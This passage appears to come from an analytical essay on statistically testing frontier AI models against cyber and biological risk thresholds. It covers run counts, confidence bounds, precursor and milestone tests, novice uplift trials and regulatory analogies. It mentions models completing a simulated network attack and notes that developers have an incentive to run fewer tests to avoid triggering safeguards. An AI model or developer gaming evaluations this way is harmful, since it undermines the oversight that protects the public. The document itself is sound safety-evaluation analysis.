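|---|---|
| None (50 attempts, 1% a year, 95% confidence) | 14,900 |
| 5 attempts a year | 1,490 |
| 500 attempts a year | 149,000 |
| Tolerated chance of 10% a year | 1,420 |
| Tolerated chance of 0.1% a year | 150,000 |
| 80% confidence | 8,000 |
| 99% confidence | 22,900 |

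The confidence level has the least effect on the number of runs required. Cutting the accepted chance of error from 20% to 1% less than triples that number, whereas it changes roughly in proportion to each of the other two inputs. Those two inputs are also much harder to settle. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. With 50 attempts a year, even the most lenient of those limits would require about 150 million clean runs.

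The calculation also assumes that attackers learn nothing from failed attempts. If they do learn, the limit for the first attempt has to be lower still.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A single success in ten runs would be enough to show that a model is over the limit of one in 5,000. A model at the limit would succeed at least once in ten runs only 0.2% of the time. The lower 95% bound after one success in ten is about 0.5%, which is 25 times the limit. Even one success in 255 runs would be enough at the same confidence level.

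A few runs can therefore show that a model has crossed a strict threshold, but cannot show that it hasn't. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) likewise say in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations in general can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. Even 14,900 runs without a success would not make up for poor elicitation.

The rarity of the harm affects how uneven the evidence is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at a given rate with the hypothesis that it does so at half that rate. The test has 520 prompts, the same number as a widely used safety benchmark.

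| Higher and lower rate of harmful answers | Effect of no harmful answers in 520 | Effect of exactly one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Odds shift 14-fold towards the lower rate | Odds shift 7-fold towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3-fold towards the lower rate | 1.5-fold towards the higher rate |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | Almost none | 2-fold towards the higher rate |

A test that produces no harmful answers is good evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. Kaur calculates that even 100,000 prompts without a harmful answer could not halve the odds of the higher of two possible harm rates if that higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

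In the first row, a result with no harmful answers is stronger evidence than one harmful answer, which Kaur presents as a reversal of the usual asymmetry. But both results are evidence for the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have given about five harmful answers. The reversal therefore doesn't justify discounting a success when the limit is one in 5,000.

Kaur's more useful suggestion is to improve the test instead of lengthening it. Suppose a procedure brings out the harmful behaviour in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to bring out the behaviour in a model, the odds shift ninefold towards "acceptable", as much as they would after about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the second row of the table. A procedure that succeeds with 90% of both kinds provides no evidence about which kind a model is. The two percentages are hard to measure, because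 that requires models already known to be dangerous or acceptable.

### Deciding when the evidence is incomplete

Anterola and colleagues propose a rule that relies on the stronger kind of evidence. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once the lower confidence bound on a model's rate of completing "The Last Ones" rises above zero. The number of runs, the agent program and the budget of 100 million tokens would be fixed in advance. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero to a threshold such as 5% because a specific percentage is easier to dispute, and because no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

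OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 runs, and the newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, so both would have triggered the rule. Anterola and colleagues report that, in practice, OpenAI introduced safeguards under its High threshold, while Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

The confidence bound is meant to keep one lucky run from deciding the result, but the exact lower bound is above zero after even one success. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would trigger the rule in about 10% of ten-run tests and 63% of hundred-run tests. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a reason to do fewer runs, so it is essential to fix the number in advance.

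Rules based on the lower bound put the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is dangerous. That same model with a 1% success probability is 50 times over the limit of one in 5,000, and attackers making 50 attempts a year would have about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet the model would get through a ten-run test without a success 90% of the time.

A rule based on the upper bound reverses the burden of proof by treating a model as over the limit until tests show otherwise. OpenAI applied the same principle qualitatively when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out Critical capabilities. With 14,900 runs, a rule that clears only models with no successes would wrongly clear a model over the limit at most 5% of the time. But it would also wrongly reject a model at half the limit about 78% of the time and one at a tenth of the limit about 26% of the time.

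How many false alarms to accept depends on their cost compared with the cost of a miss. If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, stronger safeguards have the lower expected cost whenever

probability that the model is over the limit > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 99 times as costly, the cut-off is 1%. Safeguards are then worthwhile even when the model is probably safe.

False alarms delay products and inconvenience legitimate users. If every new model counts as over the limit, the threshold also stops distinguishing the models that need the most protection. Developers bear much of the harm from a false alarm, but outsiders bear most of the harm from a miss, so Koessler and colleagues would prefer regulators to set the limits, with a wider safety margin for severe or irreversible harm. Dutch nuclear rules include such a margin by lowering the acceptable probability a hundredfold for every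 tenfold rise in the number of deaths.

Developers also need a margin because models improve between tests. Shah and colleagues describe setting the pass mark some distance before the threshold, measured in months or training compute. If a model's success probability could rise tenfold before the next test, the pass mark has to be a tenth of the limit, and the number of clean runs needed to show that the model is below it rises from 14,900 to about 149,000.

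British nuclear regulation uses two limits, so uncertain cases don't have to be classed as either acceptable or unacceptable. The yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could treat unresolved test results similarly, for example by releasing the model only to vetted customers while testing continues.

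### Four substitutes for testing the rare event

Nobody is likely to run 14,900 complete attacks on each new model, so a practical threshold has to be based on something easier to test. Each of the following substitutes simplifies testing by adding an assumption.

An evaluator could set the threshold on an easier precursor task, assuming that any model capable of the real attack can also do the precursor. Success at the precursor is then an early warning. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* recommends testing both at the critical level of difficulty and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can see when a model is approaching that level.

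Clearing a model because it failed at the precursor requires a much stronger assumption. Ten failures are consistent with a success probability of up to 26% on the precursor, so the evaluator has to assume that success is about 1,300 times less likely on the real attack. If a model has a constant chance of failing per minute, the real attack would only have to take people six times as long as the precursor. On the much flatter curve that fitted Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons, it would have to take them about 350,000 times as long. Adding safeguards when a model succeeds at a precursor is therefore sensible, but a failure does little to justify omitting them.

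Dividing the attack into milestones saves far more runs. With four necessary milestones, the success probability at each could be as high as 0.119, because 0.119^4 is about 0.0002. If all the runs fail, six at each milestone, or 24 in total, are enough to meet the 95% standard, instead of 14,900.

Those 24 runs are enough only if, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues specify, the attacker cannot skip a milestone or do better at one than it would from the evaluator's prepared starting point. A failed attack must also erase all progress. If the attacker could resume each attempt from the last milestone it had passed, its chance of finishing within 50 attempts would rise from 1% to 89% at the same success rates.

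Testing only the most vulnerable realistic environment reduces the number of environments needed, but not the number of runs needed in that environment. A model that stays below the limit there should stay below it everywhere, so nobody has to agree on how to weight different environments. This assumes that the chosen network is the one most vulnerable to this particular model, which may not be the one a human intruder would pick. Somebody also has to decide what counts as realistic, because there is nearly always a more neglected network, and almost every model will cross the threshold if the test includes it.

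A fixed list of protected targets would help. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A comparable list for cyberattacks could contain only targets where a break-in would cause the severe harm the risk threshold is meant to limit. Otherwise, the test would mostly measure whether a model can break into poorly secured businesses.

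The remaining option is to limit two numbers, such as the average success probability across all environments and the average over the 1% where attacks succeed most often. A model with an overall average of 0.0002 could still have a success probability of 0.02 in that 1% if it always failed elsewhere. Attackers who made all 50 attempts there would have about a 64% chance of at least one success. Limiting the average for that 1% to a value below 0.02 would reduce this risk.

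The second limit should depend on how well attackers can pick targets. If they choose at random, the average is enough. If they can always find the vulnerable networks, the second limit has to be 0.0002 as well, and the average becomes irrelevant. The evaluator also needs a list of networks that includes the vulnerable ones. US nuclear regulation already uses paired limits, one for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles.

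### When the model helps a person

Rare successes are even harder to study when the threshold concerns uplift, as it usually does for biological threats, because estimating uplift requires comparing a group of people who use the AI with a group who don't.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public laboratory trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading language models and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

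| Result | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Estimate for a typical task, from all the data | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

The result in the first row is compatible with the model cutting novices' success rate by three quarters and also with the model more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, so it was too small for the rates they found. An 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6% would require roughly 320 people in each group.

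Suppose a company had set its threshold at a doubling of novices' success. These models would be classed as below the threshold under a rule that required proof of a doubling, but over it under a rule that used the upper bound. The two rules would also give different results with the pooled estimate of 1.42, although Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing how few participants finished.

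This problem has already come up in practice. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's own trials with a twofold threshold gave 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, without confidence intervals. A result of 1.97 from a small trial is very weak evidence that the true figure is below 2.

The models appeared more useful when measured by partial progress than by final results. Participants with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored, and grew cells about six days earlier. A threshold based on milestones might therefore have detected an effect that did not show in the final results. It is unknown whether more of these participants would eventually have finished.

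Written tests showed a much larger effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models were of about the same generation as in the laboratory trial, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks and how people used the models. The result of a written precursor test would have easily exceeded a twofold threshold, although the laboratory trial found no clear effect.

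Some of that gap may close. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. In the laboratory, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also comes from mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the more capable models that followed.

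Even a precise ratio would not measure risk. As Koessler and colleagues point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The dispute over a probabilistic threshold

Supporters of a numerical threshold can point out that some existing thresholds would need little change. Under one company policy quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a model crosses the threshold if a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. The policy already specifies the attacker, the budget and the kind of target. Replacing "substantial" with 10% would let two evaluators find out whether they disagree about the model or only about what "substantial" means.

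Some companies have based thresholds on numbers other than a success probability. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Magic's threshold is a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks, and an early OpenAI framework proposed a doubling of productivity on key cyber tasks. Those figures are easier to measure than a rare success, but they don't indicate how likely an attack is to work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) objects that capability thresholds measure only the source of risk, and argues that numerical risk estimates would let decision-makers set and enforce concrete limits.

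Critics reply that much of the risk depends on factors outside the model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists this among the limitations of testing, since the danger also depends on how resilient society is and what other tools become available. In the worked example, the limit of one in 5,000 was calculated entirely from the tolerated risk and the expected number of attempts. If attackers made 500 attempts instead of 50, the limit would fall to one in 50,000, and a model that had been below the limit could now exceed it without changing.

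The harm from each success also varies. Anterola and colleagues estimate, mostly from illustrative assumptions, that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in cybercrime damage. If defenders' own AI prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing and similar low-skill attacks, the figure would fall to $30.7 billion. They decline to set a numerical threshold for biological attacks because there is no usable record of how often people attempt sophisticated attacks, how often those attacks succeed, or how many people would die.

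The objection is right about where the risk comes from, but it doesn't rule out a threshold on success probability. A government could publish the tolerated risk and the number of attempts it expects, and developers could measure success in agreed environments, so each side would provide the information it knows best. If the government later raised its forecast of attempts, a finished model could exceed the limit. That would be awkward for the developer, but the model would have become more dangerous to release.

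The division of labour is imperfect because developers influence the number of attempts through price and access. Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the added damage below $1 billion would require restrictions that cut harmful exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates. They know of no evidence that existing restrictions achieve this. A developer that relied on restricted access to justify a higher limit would have to test the restrictions as well as the model.

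Verification is the harder problem for a probabilistic threshold. A rule such as "one success in ten runs on this network, with this budget, requires stronger safeguards" is practical, and an outside evaluator can check it. But if a rule lets a developer omit safeguards when the success probability is below one in 5,000, ten failures alone are too little evidence to apply it. The developer would need thousands more runs or a convincing argument for one of the assumptions that replace them.
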